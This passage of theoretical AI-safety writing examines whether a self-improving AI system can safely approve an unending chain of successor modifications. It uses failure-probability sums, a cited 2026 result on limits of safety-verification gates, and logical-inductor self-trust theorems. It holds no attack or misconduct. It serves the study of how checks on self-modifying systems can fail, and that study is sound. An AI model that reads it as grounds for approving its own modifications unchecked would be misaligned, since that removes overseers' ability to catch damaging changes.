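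If the series of modifications has no end, the risks must also shrink fast enough to keep the overall chance of failure low. Suppose the first modification has a 1 in 1,000² risk of failure, the next 1 in 1,001², and so on. The chance that none of them ever fails is 99.9%. If the risks are instead 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,001, and so on, the chance of no failure drops to half after 999 modifications and keeps falling towards 0. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) formally requires that the risks have a finite sum and that the system keep accepting improvements without end. It proves that these two conditions can conflict for gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe, most strongly when the risks shrink as they do in the first example.

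The calculation depends on two assumptions that a defender of mere reliability can question. It treats the failures as independent, but if all the successors rely on the same method, much of the doubt about each is the same doubt about that method. An agent that is 99.9% sure a method is sound, and certain that a sound method never fails, can be at least 99.9% sure that a thousand uses will all succeed. The calculation also treats every failure as final. If later versions can notice and repair earlier mistakes, a chain of fallible successors may do well for a long time, as a line of scientists does. The reply is strongest for changes that damage the goals or judgment a successor would need to notice that something had gone wrong.

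The theorems about logical inductors guarantee that the shortfalls in an inductor's self-trust tend to 0, but this does not establish reliability, since the risks of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,001 and so on also tend to 0. An agent that relied on such a theorem to approve each successor would still need to know how fast its errors shrink, and there is no general way to calculate that for a logical inductor.
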